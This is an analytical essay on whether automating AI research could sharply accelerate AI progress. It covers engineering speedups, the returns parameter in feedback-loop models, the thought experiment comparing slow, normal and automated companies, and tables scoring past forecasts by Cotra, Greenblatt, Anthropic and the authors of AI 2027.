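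An engineer who judged electricity by the first converted factories would have badly underestimated it. The gains arrived about four decades after the first central power stations, partly because owners had little reason to abandon buildings that still worked. Someone who foresaw the new factories in 1890 and expected them soon would have been thirty years too early. David's case supports a larger eventual effect than early use suggests, but it counts against a fast one.

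AI companies can reorganise much faster than factory owners because they can change how they write software without putting up new buildings. Judging by Kwa's figures, the mix of work at Anthropic may already have changed. Mathematics may be at an earlier stage. In a discussion that OpenAI hosted, the mathematician Terence Tao compared using AI within existing methods to driving cars on roads built for horses, and expected more from methods designed around AI.

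Cotra has described what such a reorganisation might look like in software. Nobody can usefully divide a one-hour debugging job among several people, because each step depends on the one before, but a project that takes months is easier to split up. If agents could reliably do 80-hour tasks, some could divide up a project while others did the parts, and all could keep far more detailed records than people have the patience for. Cotra thinks this probably won't work completely, since splitting up a six-month project so cleanly might itself take two months. But she thinks it could work for a surprisingly large class of projects.

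### Faster engineering and faster progress

Even if researchers do underestimate how much their work will change, AI progress might speed up much less. Ryan Greenblatt distinguished the two in 2025, when he considered AI systems that could succeed half the time at self-contained engineering tasks that would take a person at an AI company 8 hours. He guessed that these systems would make research engineers about twice as fast, and thought a speedup of more than four times was unlikely.

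Greenblatt estimated that doubling the speed of engineering would make AI progress about 1.2 times faster, and quadrupling it about 1.5 times faster. The effect on progress is smaller because engineering is only one of several inputs to research, and better algorithms and software account for only about 55% of AI progress by his estimate. Much of the rest comes from larger training runs. He called even these speedup figures somewhat generous. He gave a 15% chance that such systems would more than double the pace of progress, and expected much larger speedups once AI could do all of the research.

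Greenblatt expected a period of perhaps 1.5 to 4 years in which AI transformed engineering at these companies without fully automating research. He thought this would mislead some sceptics into saying that the intelligence explosion had already happened without harm, although he and others had never predicted a huge speedup at that stage. He thought it would also mislead some company employees, who would be so impressed that they repeatedly announced that full automation would arrive within months.

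Lambert draws a similar distinction in *I expect rapid progress but not towards general superintelligence* (Lambert, 2026). He agrees that within a few years AI will be superhuman at the engineering needed to run models across many chips. He thinks so many leading researchers expect AI to outperform them at their jobs because they see engineering speeding up enormously and assume that the rest will follow. Lambert expects experiments to become far easier without making the models "dramatically different in nature". If so, these researchers are right that engineering will speed up but overestimate the effects.

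Schulman told Patel that a model able to write far more code than a person doesn't make its user 100 times more productive. But according to *我们距离RSI还有多远？*, 张's Chinese account of the same discussion, Schulman and the other two guests all found a tenfold gain in AI researchers' productivity within two years credible. If that means a labour uplift of 10, research would be about 3.5 times faster under the formula Kwa borrowed from Greenblatt.

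Greenblatt's forecast of the pace of progress now looks too low. His central estimate was that AI would be speeding up progress by a factor of about 1.1 by around the end of 2026. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate from METR's assessment of Anthropic that AI has sped up progress there by a factor of about 1.7, although METR's underlying estimate has a wide range. Part of the error was that AI improved sooner than he assumed. He expected a 16-hour time horizon at about the end of 2026, but Opus 4.6 had reached about 12 hours by February. His distinction between engineering and the pace of progress is still sound, because a forecaster can be wrong about either or both.

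### Errors in the other direction

Engineers are also known for expecting things to happen too soon. Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky coined the term "planning fallacy" for people's tendency to underestimate how long their own projects will take. Roger Buehler, Dale Griffin and Michael Ross (1994) asked students when they would finish their theses. The students predicted 34 days on average but took 55. Even when asked to assume that everything would go wrong, they predicted an average of only 49 days. Kjetil Moløkken and Magne Jørgensen (2003) reviewed surveys of software projects and found that 60 to 80% took more time or effort than planned.

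Automating AI research is a software project, so the people working on it may underestimate how long it will take. Buehler and colleagues found that people underestimated their own completion times but not other people's. This could help explain why company researchers see a clearer path than academics do, though it doesn't establish which group is right. Engineers can also misjudge their present speed. In a 2025 METR trial, developers thought AI had made them faster when it had slowed them down.

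The planning fallacy and the underestimation argument can both apply. Engineers might expect a particular tool to work sooner than it does and still fail to imagine how much a working version will change their job, as happened with electricity. Nobody has shown whether the error about timing or the error about the size of the effect is larger for AI research.

### How large is the error?

The claim that experts underestimate AI is a forecast only if it specifies an amount and a period. If an engineer predicts a 20% gain, the claim is equally consistent with a gain of 50%, threefold or a hundredfold, so anyone could use it to defend any higher forecast. Cotra's revision is more useful because she raised a specific forecast for the end of 2026, from 24 hours to more than 100. In *Exponentially counterintuitive*, Kucharski recommends writing predictions down, even privately, because people tend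 to forget that they failed to imagine exponential growth.

Experts' famous mistakes go in both directions, so they don't show whether experts usually underestimate change. In 1933 the physicist Ernest Rutherford dismissed useful atomic power as "moonshine", and the first nuclear reactor was running nine years later. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI, overestimated change when he predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. Finding the average error requires a set of forecasts chosen before anyone knew the results.

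Recent forecasts have also missed in both directions. In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) reported having seen reasonable arguments that 2025 would bring very fast progress, perhaps an 8-hour time horizon by August, and that this hadn't happened. The time horizon was doubling about every 135 days, faster than the historical 210 days, but there had been no very large jump.

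In 2026, by contrast, forecasters were mostly surprised by how fast AI was advancing. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* raises the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 from about 15% to just under 30%. Lifland and colleagues call the measured acceleration at Anthropic "very unexpected". Even Kokotajlo, the most bullish of them, had put the chance of AI that a company would prefer to its entire human research staff at only 50% before 2029. They now all expect it in 2027. Patel, whose forecast moved further, writes in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) that earlier in the year he would have put superintelligence at least "the better part of a decade" away, and that he now expects it by 2030.

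These revisions show that even people who expected rapid change were surprised by the pace of progress in 2026. They are weaker evidence that the earlier dates were wrong, because the predicted events haven't happened yet and forecasters can overreact to a fast year. They also come from professional forecasters and commentators, so they are little evidence of whether engineers are worse than others at predicting AI progress.

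The argument is a good reason to discount engineers' reports of small gains from today's tools when forecasting engineering two or more years ahead. It is a much weaker reason to expect faster AI progress. If an engineer expects AI to double the speed of engineering and the speed instead quadruples, the estimated speedup in progress rises only from 1.2 to 1.5 under Greenblatt's conversion. Anyone who expects a tenfold speedup in progress needs other reasons, such as evidence that AI can choose good experiments or that each improvement makes the next one easier to find.

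## The view that automated research will speed itself up

Most people who make the case for a much larger speedup accept that AI research has diminishing returns, so improvements get harder to find. But they argue that once AI does the research, every improvement also enlarges the research workforce, and that the workforce could grow faster than the problems get harder.

Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) give a full statement of this view in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* They define an intelligence explosion as an AI-driven acceleration that compresses years of advances into months or less. They call the evidence preliminary but think it suggests that such an explosion is possible. Alan Chan also led *Measuring AI R&D Automation*, and the newer paper's 21 co-authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of deep learning, as well as researchers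 at OpenAI and Anthropic.

### How the loop works

In its simplest form, the loop starts from full automation and has four steps:

1. A company runs as many AI researchers as its chips allow.
2. The AI researchers find better algorithms, training methods or training data.
3. The company uses these to run the same AI on less computing power, so that its chips can hold more copies, or to train a more capable AI.
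4. The larger or more capable workforce looks for the next improvement.

Older technologies have had similar loops. Engineers have long used computers to design better chips, for example, but people still did much of the work. Chan and colleagues think AI research may differ because AI would do a growing share of it. A company can also put better software to use almost immediately, whereas new chips take years to design and manufacture. Most analysis therefore concerns a loop that improves only software. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) examines much the same scenario as the software-only singularity that Erdil and Kokotajlo disagreed about, under a different name.

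The automated workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips can generate about 10 trillion tokens (word fragments) a day. In one set of AI research tests, models produced about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours. Dividing the first number by the second gives the equivalent of 20 million researchers, compared with the thousands that leading AI companies employ. Chan and colleagues say this figure could be off by a factor of ten either way.

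This calculation assumes that an AI as good as a human expert costs no more to run than today's models. Forethought points out that the first such systems might need to think for thousands of seconds to match one second of an expert's thinking. Ten million copies would then do the work of only a few thousand people, at least until the systems became cheaper to run.

### When progress speeds up and when it fades

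Forethought illustrates the loop with a toy model in which all progress consists of research papers. One AI researcher writes one paper a month, and two papers are enough to double efficiency. After two months, the same chips can therefore run two AI researchers. If the next doubling takes six papers, the two researchers need three months. If the doubling after that takes 18 papers, four researchers need four and a half months. Progress slows down in this example because the number of papers needed triples each time the workforce doubles.

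Now suppose that each doubling takes only 1.5 times as many papers as the last. Two AI researchers write the next three papers in a month and a half, and four of them write the four and a half after that in just over a month. Improvements still get harder to find, but progress accelerates because the number of papers needed grows more slowly than the number of researchers.

The returns parameter, r, puts this condition into a single number: how many times software efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort, meaning all the research anyone has done so far, doubles once. If A is software efficiency and R is cumulative effort, A is proportional to R^r. To double A, researchers have to multiply R by 2^(1/r), so each doubling takes 2^(1/r) times as much work as the one before. With full automation and a fixed stock of chips, twice as many AI researchers are available for each new doubling.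 Therefore

time for one doubling ÷ time for the previous doubling = 2^(1/r) ÷ 2 = 2^(1/r − 1).

When r is 1, the exponent is zero and every doubling takes equally long, which is ordinary exponential growth. When r is above 1, the exponent is negative and each doubling takes less time than the last, and when r is below 1, each takes more.

Forethought estimated that software efficiency was doubling about every six months in early 2025 and guessed that full automation might cut the doubling time to a month or two. The table starts with a doubling time of one month and covers five doublings.

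| Doubling | Efficiency afterwards, compared with the start | Days needed if r = 0.7 | Days needed if r = 1.4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 times | 30 | 30 |
| 2 | 4 times | 41 | 25 |
| 3 | 8 times | 55 | 20 |
| 4 | 16 times | 74 | 17 |
| 5 | 32 times | 100 | 14 |
| All five | 32 times | 300 | 106 |

At r = 0.7, each doubling takes about 2.7 times as much work as the last, so it takes 35% longer even with twice the workforce. At r = 1.4, each doubling takes only about 1.6 times as much work, so with twice the workforce it takes 18% less time.

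In the r = 0.7 column, the feedback loop speeds up progress at first but then fades. AI keeps improving AI throughout, and software becomes 32 times as efficient in ten months. But by the seventh doubling, progress has slowed to its pre-automation rate of one doubling every six months. Forethought calls this a "fizzle", although it would fit about three years of software progress into the first 14 months.

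### What the model assumes

The figures in the table depend on a long list of assumptions:

- AI does all of the research from the first day.
- The company's stock of chips stays fixed, and so does the share it uses to run AI researchers.
- Doubling software efficiency doubles the amount of research effort.
- The AI researchers never run short of data or of computing power for experiments.
- Two AI researchers working at the same time achieve exactly twice as much as one.
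- The company can use each improvement at once, without waiting to train a new model.
- r doesn't change as research advances.
- Nobody deliberately slows the process down.
- The first doubling takes one month.

The model assumes a fixed number of chips, which is conservative because companies will keep buying more. Most of its other assumptions make the feedback loop stronger. Critics have focused on the assumption about computing power for experiments, but several of the others matter too.

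Treating efficiency as extra researchers is questionable because more researchers can't always make up for less ability. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) objects that models that do this imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the work on OpenAI's first GPT model. The paper separates capability, the share of research tasks that AI can do, from efficiency, how much research a given amount of computing power yields on those tasks.

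This objection doesn't clearly favour the sceptics. If a million mediocre researchers can't match one brilliant one, running more copies of the same AI achieves less than the model predicts. But training a slightly smarter AI then achieves more, and Chan and colleagues give this as one reason the true r could be higher than existing estimates. The objection does mean that the simple model mainly describes growth in the amount of AI labour, not growth in intelligence.

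The assumption about simultaneous work affects how fast progress accelerates. Chan and colleagues use a more general equation from the economics of innovation:

dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ.

Here E is the research effort at a given moment, β measures how quickly ideas get harder to find, and λ measures how much output grows when more researchers work at once. Under full automation, E grows in proportion to A. The growth rate of A is then proportional to A^(λ−β), so it rises over time if λ is larger than β. Since r equals λ/β in this model, the threshold is again r = 1.

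Chan and colleagues then use values estimated from past AI research, 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, and start from a doubling time of 4.5 months. With these inputs, each doubling takes 76% as long as the last, and progress is ten times as fast as today after about a year and a half.

The value for λ looks high, because it implies that twice as many researchers produce 2.6 times as much. Ord (2026), in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, explains that λ is normally at most 1, because researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. With λ at 1 and the same r, the tenfold pace would arrive after nearly two years. On the other hand, the calculation starts from today's pace and leaves out any initial jump from adding millions of AI researchers.

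### The time it takes to go round the loop

If r stayed at 1.4, the doublings in the table would keep getting shorter, and efficiency would become infinite after about 170 days. Ray Solomonoff, one of the founders of AI, described the same pattern for computer chips in 1985. If computers do the research and the first doubling of computing speed takes two years, the next takes one year, the one after that six months, and speed becomes infinite by the end of the fourth year. Ord doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen. The model must stop matching reality at some point before it predicts an infinite value.

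Ord attributes the limit to the "generation time", the time needed for one trip round the loop. The simple model treats improvement as continuous, as if an AI researcher became slightly better the moment it had an idea. In practice, a company may have to train a new model first, and Chan and colleagues note that large training runs can take three months or more. Ord proves that growth can't become infinite within a finite time unless the generation time shrinks towards zero.

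If each generation of AI takes a fixed time to train, the feedback loop slows but doesn't stop. Suppose r is 1.4 and research starts at the speed used in the table, but the company can upgrade its AI researchers only once every three months. Efficiency is then about 3 times its original level after three months, 15 times after six, 98 times after nine and 1,200 times after a year. Each generation still improves by a larger factor than the last. Training time is therefore a good reason to reject the infinite result, but a much weaker reason to expect modest progress.

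Companies could also shorten the wait for better models. In Forethought's example, a new algorithm makes training 30 times as efficient. A company could use part of that gain to finish training in a third of the time and the rest to train a model with ten times the effective compute. It could also improve an existing model with better tools and shorter rounds of additional training. Nobody knows how much such methods can achieve.

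Even without these delays, r would eventually fall below 1, because there is a limit to what a fixed number of chips can do. Forethought's *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?* (2025) therefore describes accelerating growth as one part of an S-shaped curve that later flattens. Its historical example of accelerating growth is the human population, which took about 1,100 years to double from the year 0, 140 years from 1760, and 40 years from 1960. More people had more ideas about how to grow food, which made it possible to feed more people.

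That loop has faded too, because people had fewer children as they became richer, not because farmers reached a physical limit. Extra output therefore no longer led to extra people. An AI company could similarly break its own loop by using its more efficient software to serve customers rather than to do more research.

### The slow company and the fast one

The returns parameter determines whether progress accelerates after full automation, but not the size of the initial jump. Forethought's five interviewees expected at most a twentyfold speedup from far more labour.

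Chan and colleagues suggest imagining the reverse case, in which the field has a tenth as many researchers as today, or they work at a tenth of the speed. AI progress would probably slow dramatically, so a large increase in researchers' number and speed might accelerate it just as dramatically. Forecasters have debated at length a more detailed version of this thought experiment, which compares three companies with the same total computing power.

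| | Slow company | Normal company | Automated company |
|---|---|---|---|
| Research staff | 800 | 4,000 | 200,000 |
| Quality of staff | Typical of today's leading companies | What a leading company could hire in a few years | Equal to the 100 best in the world |
| Time to work | 1 week | 1 year | 50 years |
| Chips | 500 million | 10 million | 200,000 |
| Chips multiplied by years | 10 million | 10 million | 10 million |

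The working times represent thinking speed. An AI that thinks 50 times as fast as a person can do 50 years of thinking in one year, but it gets only one-fiftieth of a year of computing from its chips for each year of thinking.

Intuitively, most people expect the slow company to achieve far less than the normal one. The person who devised the comparison guessed that the normal company would need at most a tenth of its year to match the slow one. Anyone who agrees, but expects little from the automated company, has to explain why extra labour should stop helping at about the level companies have today. A civilisation whose researchers thought 50 times slower than ours could make the same comparison, and it would be wrong to conclude that thinking at our speed would help little. By this reasoning, the automated company might improve its algorithms about 20 times as fast as the normal one.

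The intuition can mislead because losing labour may slow research much more than gaining labour speeds it up. Suppose labour and computing power matter equally, and the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. If a company has L times the normal company's labour and the same computing power, its research runs at 2/(1/L + 1) times the normal pace. Research is then about 25 times slower with a fiftieth of the labour, but less than twice as fast with 50 times the labour. Someone who believes this can agree that the slow company would be much slower and still expect little speedup from the automated one.

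The gain would be this small only if research today were already close to the point where computing power holds it back. That could result from how companies choose to divide their spending between staff and chips. Defenders of the thought experiment reply that companies can't hire people who think 50 times as fast at any salary, so they can't have chosen the best possible balance. They add that the computing power available for AI research has grown more than ten-million-fold since 2012, and that both labour and chips have remained useful throughout.

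The slow company is also a slightly unfair comparison. It has 625,000 chips for each researcher and too little time to finish an ordinary large training run, so it would fail partly because its methods were designed for a different mix of people and chips. A company that had always worked under these conditions would have automated more of its testing and found ways to finish training in a day. Having few, slow researchers is therefore probably less harmful than it first seems, and the gain one can infer from that harm is smaller too.

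Coordination is another problem, because a thousand AI research groups might find the same 20 insights 50 times over. One critic favored an estimate of a tenfold speedup over a twentyfold one for this reason. But making researchers faster leads to less duplication than adding more of them, and the automated company's researchers are both faster and more numerous.

A large initial jump would matter even if progress then slowed. Suppose full automation makes software progress 20 times as fast, so that the first doubling takes nine days instead of six months, and r is only 0.7. Progress slows from the first day, but it doesn't return to its old pace until some 16 months later, when software is about 1,000 times as efficient. That gain would have taken five years at the old pace. Sceptics who expect modest gains therefore need to show that the initial jump is small, which diminishing returns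 alone don't establish.

### How far and how soon

Forethought estimates that r for software is around 1, almost exactly on the threshold for acceleration, so it gives a roughly 50% chance that the software loop alone would make progress accelerate after full automation. It also considers two slower loops, one in which AI designs better chips and one in which AI and robots build more of them.

| What AI improves | Chance that progress accelerates |
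|---|---|
| Software | 50% |
| Chip design | 65% |
| Software and chip design | 75% |
| Chip production | 80% |
| All three | 90% |

The combined chances are higher because the r values of separate loops add up. Two loops with an r of 0.6 each would fade alone but accelerate together. Forethought calls these numbers very rough, and they leave out regulation and any decision to slow down. The loops most likely to accelerate also depend on factories and machines, so they could take much longer to get going. A 90% chance of eventual acceleration is compatible with Lambert's and Naam's doubts about a sudden software-driven takeoff.

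None of these percentages includes a date for full automation, but Clark gives one in *Automating AI Research*, a May 2026 issue of his newsletter. He puts the chance of AI research without human involvement by the end of 2028 at 60% or more. He means a system that could plausibly build its own successor without help. He didn't expect this in 2026, but thought that within a year or two someone might show a small model training its successor from start to finish.

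Clark's main reason is that AI research is mostly engineering. Occasionally somebody has an idea as important as the transformer, the design behind today's language models. The rest of the time, researchers take a system that works, make it bigger, see what breaks, fix it and start again. AI can already do much of this, and can manage teams of other AI systems. So even an AI with no original ideas could keep improving its successors, though more slowly than one that had them.

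In May, Clark saw only tentative signs of such originality. Ten years after AlphaGo played a surprising move against a human champion, no more impressive insight from an AI had replaced that move as the standard example. This caveat is weaker now that AI can solve Millennium Prize problems, although Clark had already warned that mathematics might be unusually well suited to AI.

Other forecasters gave lower odds around the same time. Redwood Research put the chance of full automation by the end of 2028 at just under 30%. In the first-quarter update from his forecasting group, the AI Futures Project, Kokotajlo gave mid-2028 as his median date for a coding-only milestone, an AI that a company would rather keep than its human software engineers.

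Part of the gap may come from definitions. An AI that could plausibly build its own successor, at any speed, is close to Cotra's "adequacy", which she expects well before full automation. Clark's forecast also doesn't imply any particular value of r, since a company could have an AI that builds its successor in 2028 even if each generation takes longer than the last.

Chan and colleagues are less specific about dates. They think AI is on track to do most AI research within a few years and possibly all of it. They say the productivity gains so far are too small to start a self-sustaining loop, though newer systems are probably getting close.

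### What experts agree on

The Georgetown workshop brought together people from AI companies, government, universities and civil society, some of whom expected an intelligence explosion and some of whom didn't. Toner and colleagues report broad agreement that an explosion is possible and that governments should prepare for one now. Most participants also expected companies to keep increasing their use of AI in research, but they disagreed widely about how likely an explosion was. Those with strong opinions tended to expect either rapid progress towards AI far more capable than people, or slower progress that levels off while AI is still worse than people at some important tasks.

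They also disagreed about what other work an AI that had automated AI research could do. Some thought it obvious that such a system would succeed at many other kinds of work. Others expected it to need large amounts of new data for each field, or months of trial and error in laboratories and factories. If the others are right, an intelligence explosion inside an AI company might have little effect outside it for some time, which would give governments a chance to respond. But the company could also keep its progress secret until large effects suddenly appeared.

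Toner and colleagues concluded that new evidence might not settle the main dispute, because both sides can explain away results they didn't expect. At the time, AI models were surprisingly bad at using a mouse and keyboard. Someone who expected slow progress could take this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while someone who expected fast progress could blame poor software tools and predict that models would soon catch up. When AI takes over more research tasks, people who expect fast progress see evidence that AI is increasingly speeding up its own development. Those who expect slow progress can answer that companies are automating the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will run into the hard ones sooner.

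The measurements available at the time were weakest where the two sides disagreed most. Toner and colleagues arranged research skills as a ladder, with engineering at the bottom, followed by running experiments, coming up with ideas, and setting a research strategy. They knew of several benchmarks for engineering and a few for experiments, but none for ideas or strategy. They suggested measuring how quickly AI climbs the lower rungs, since evidence about the highest ones might not appear until shortly before full automation.

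## How past forecasts of AI progress compare with what happened

A forecast that gives a number and a date is harder to explain away than a general expectation of fast or slow progress. The table below collects forecasts that bear on AI research automation, mostly from people who follow AI closely. In August 2021, Jacob Steinhardt, a machine learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, published forecasts of benchmark scores that he had commissioned from professional forecasters. Around the start of 2025, 421 people answered an AI Digest survey about AI progress that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares their median answers with the results. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared the predictions in their own scenario with what happened.

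| Forecast | Made | Outcome | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steinhardt's forecasters: best MATH score of 12.7% by June 2022 | August 2021 | 50.3% | Too low by 38 points |
| AI Digest survey: RE-Bench score of 1.1 by the end of 2025 | Start of 2025 | 1.13 | About right |
| Same survey: FrontierMath, 40% | Start of 2025 | 40.7% | About right |
| Same survey: SWE-bench Verified, 88% | Start of 2025 | 80.9% | Too high by 7 points |
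| Same survey: OSWorld, 60% | Start of 2025 | 72.6% | Too low by 13 points |
| Same survey: Cybench, 62% | Start of 2025 | 82% | Too low by 20 points |
| Same survey: combined annualised revenue of OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI, $16 billion | Start of 2025 | $30.4 billion | Too low by almost half |
| Same survey: Americans who call technology the country's main problem, 2% | Start of 2025 | 0.6% | About three times too high |
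| Amodei: AI writes 90% of code by September 2025 at the latest | March 2025 | Not reached in time | Too early |
| Anthropic: "powerful AI" by early 2027 | March 2025 | Open until July 2027 | – |
| *AI 2027*: SWE-bench Verified, 85% by mid-2025 | April 2025 | 74.5% | Too high by 10.5 points |
| *AI 2027*: OpenAI's annualised revenue reaches $18 billion in 2025 | April 2025 | About $20 billion | Too low by a tenth |
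| METR's pilot: 20% (experts) or 8% (superforecasters) chance of a threefold acceleration before 2029 | 2025 | Open | – |
| Cotra: 24-hour time horizon by the end of 2026 | January 2026 | About 12 hours in February, at least 16 in March, no reliable figure since | Probably too low, perhaps by a factor of 4 |
| Greenblatt: progress speedup of 1.15 to 1.3 in 2026 | Undated | About 2 at Anthropic, of which about 1.7 from AI | Gain from AI 2 to 5 times larger than forecast |

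### Benchmarks and real effects

In 2021, the best model solved about 7% of MATH, a set of competition math problems, and Steinhardt's forecasters expected 52% by June 2025. A Google model reached 50% in June 2022, three years before that date. Results on two of the four benchmarks in the exercise fell outside the forecasters' 90% probability ranges. Results were below the forecast only on a test of how well image recognition withstands doctored pictures.

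Forecasters did better on benchmarks in 2025. They were almost exactly right about FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, and RE-Bench, METR's set of seven open-ended machine learning problems. They overestimated scores on SWE-bench Verified, which tests whether AI can fix bugs in real Python software. Their largest benchmark error was on Cybench, a set of hacking competition problems. Some who explained their answers thought companies would be reluctant to publish high hacking scores, so part of the error came from misjudging what companies would publish.

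Respondents did worse on revenue. The survey form gave an outdated starting figure of $4.7 billion, when the three companies were already earning about $6.4 billion a year by the end of 2024. This explains only part of the error. Many respondents expected revenue to double or triple, which would have given at most $19.2 billion even from the correct starting figure, but revenue grew 4.8-fold.

Forecasters can predict a benchmark score correctly and still misjudge the consequences. For example, someone could have predicted the RE-Bench score exactly without knowing how much faster Anthropic's research would go.

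### Two low forecasts for 2026

Cotra came third in the AI Digest survey, so her forecast for 2026 is a fair test of skilled judgement. Her median was 24 hours, and her range was about 15 to 40 hours, with a one-in-five chance of a result below it and the same chance of one above it. By March METR had measured at least 16 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. METR can't measure much beyond that with its tasks, so nobody can check her median directly.

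Indirect evidence suggests that Cotra's January forecast was too low. In March she pointed out that agents had written a web browser and a compiler (a program that translates code for the computer), and had ported a large game. These jobs would take a person weeks or months, though they were unusually well specified. If her revised guess of more than 100 hours is right, the time horizon will have doubled more than four times in a year instead of a little over twice. Her January range gave such a result about a 1% chance, assuming her uncertainty was roughly bell-shaped on a logarithmic scale. That miss would be too large to attribute to ordinary bad luck, but the comparison tests one of her guesses against another.

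Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, reports that Greenblatt expected a research speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, and that METR's team hadn't expected a substantial acceleration either. METR then estimated that Anthropic was progressing about twice as fast as before and tentatively attributed about 80% of the acceleration to AI. Lifland and colleagues' figure of 1.7 for AI's contribution follows from these two estimates.

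The size of Greenblatt's error depends heavily on METR's estimate of the total. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) reports that this estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when METR includes other companies' models. If the total were 1.4 and AI caused the same share of it, AI's contribution would be about 1.3, and Greenblatt would have been right.

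### Forecasts that came due too early

Company leaders have more often overestimated the pace of progress. In March 2025 Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code within three to six months, and perhaps essentially all of it within a year. Greenblatt's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* (Redwood Research, late 2025) concludes that the 90% forecast had not come true, although AI probably wrote most of the code that Anthropic's staff committed. The forecast was also a poor test of Amodei's larger claims, because some Anthropic employees said Claude was speeding them up by only 20 to 40% when it was already writing much of their code.

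The larger claim is still open. Anthropic told the US government in March 2025 that it expected "powerful AI" in late 2026 or early 2027. By this it meant AI more capable than a Nobel Prize winner in most fields, able to work alone for weeks and to run as millions of fast copies. Greenblatt proposed three tests. Such a system should be able to:

- automate AI research almost completely, with progress at least comparable to what people achieve;
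- do nearly all the scientific research that people can do remotely, at any one company or laboratory in most fields;
- do the vast majority of white-collar work that people can do remotely.

Greenblatt would count the forecast as false if AI is obviously incapable of any of these at the start of July 2027. He gave the forecast a 6% chance of coming true. Anthropic has said in some statements that it "expects" powerful AI by then and in others only that it "could" arrive, so it is less clear how badly a failure would reflect on the company. Greenblatt assumed that Anthropic meant a probability of about 50%.

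He also worked out what would have to happen before March 2027 by compressing the timeline in *AI 2027* to 60% of its length and counting back from that date.

| Date | How much faster research engineers work, if Anthropic is right | Engineering tasks that AI completes more often than not |
|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | 1.8 times | One day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3 times | Two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5 times | Many months |
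| December 2026 | AI does virtually all research engineering | – |

Greenblatt expected December 2026 to look like the first row, with engineers about 1.75 times as fast. Progress has probably already exceeded that forecast, because by August 2026 his private estimate of labour uplift was 1.7 for AI research as a whole, and the figure for coding alone was presumably higher.

Whether Anthropic kept up with the faster path depends on which estimate one uses. Kwa's central estimate of labour uplift there in the second quarter was 2.8. In an April survey, the company's staff estimated that AI sped up their coding about 4 times. By November, staff were informally reporting an uplift of about 12 from the company's internal models, according to *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026). These figures cover different kinds of work, and the last two are self-reports.

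Greenblatt had said in advance that if there was a threefold speedup by June 2026 and AI succeeded at multi-week tasks, he would put the chance of full automation by early 2027 at about 20%, and of powerful AI at about 15%. So even if events had matched Anthropic's path until then, he would still have expected its forecast to fail. OpenAI has set a later target of automating AI research by March 2028, though its chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, presented this as a planning goal that might be quite wrong.

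### The chance of a threefold acceleration

Few forecasts are directly about the pace of AI progress. In a 2025 pilot survey, METR and the Forecasting Research Institute asked 8 experts in AI forecasting and 10 "superforecasters" (people with an outstanding record on general forecasting questions) how likely AI progress was to become three times as fast before 2029. Progress would count as three times as fast if, in some two-year period, effective compute grew by at least the same factor as it had in the six years from the start of 2018 to the start of 2024.

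The experts' median was 20% and the superforecasters' was 8%. Both groups thought growth in physical computing power was unlikely to accelerate much. They thought rapid gains were more likely in the improvements that companies make to a model after its initial training.

METR also asked what would change the participants' minds. When they supposed that AI could beat human researchers at month-long open-ended projects, the medians became 20.5% and 18%, which removed most of the disagreement. High scores on RE-Bench, whose tasks take people about a day, made little difference because many participants already expected them. If a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, the surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not, but some superforecasters, like Owen's two pessimists, still doubted that progress would speed up greatly.

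The superforecasters and experts disagreed far more about the effects on the world. For events such as global energy use doubling or halving within a year, the superforecasters' median probabilities were below 0.5%, while the experts' were above 18%. The gap remained even under the assumption of a threefold or tenfold acceleration.

The last two-year period that would count begins in January 2027, so nobody can score these forecasts yet. A doubling at one company, measured from a more recent starting point, doesn't meet the definition. The sample is also very small. Of the eight experts, one had a doctorate in computer science, one had a master's degree in a relevant field, and three others had done machine learning research. METR describes the results as only suggestive.

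### *AI 2027* and its revisions

The year 2027 was only the one that *AI 2027*'s lead authors thought most likely, though readers often treat the work as a firm prediction. AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* gives Kokotajlo's and Lifland's medians, the dates by which each saw a 50% chance of AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) then moved both medians about a year and a half earlier.

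| Date of forecast | Kokotajlo's median | Lifland's median |
|---|---|---|
| 2021 | 2029 | 2060 |
| End of 2022 | 2027 | 2050 |
| January 2024 | 2027 | 2038 |
| April 2025, when *AI 2027* appeared | 2028 | 2031 |
| November 2025 | 2030 | 2035 |
| January 2026 | December 2030 | January 2035 |
| April 2026 | About mid-2029 | About mid-2033 |

Both men moved their dates later during 2025. Lifland had corrected errors in the group's forecasting model, and Kokotajlo thought events were running somewhat slower than the scenario. Several newspapers reported this as a retreat from a confident prediction of 2027. In February 2026, Lifland and Kokotajlo graded the scenario and found that measurable quantities had advanced at roughly 65% of the predicted pace.

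In April they reversed direction and moved their forecasts earlier, mainly because AI coding had improved faster than they expected. Kokotajlo had thought that the time horizon was doubling every 5.5 months and now thought it was every 4. He had also estimated that a company would rather lose its human software engineers than its AI once AI could complete three-year tasks with 80% reliability. Opus 4.6 impressed him enough that he lowered this to one-year tasks.

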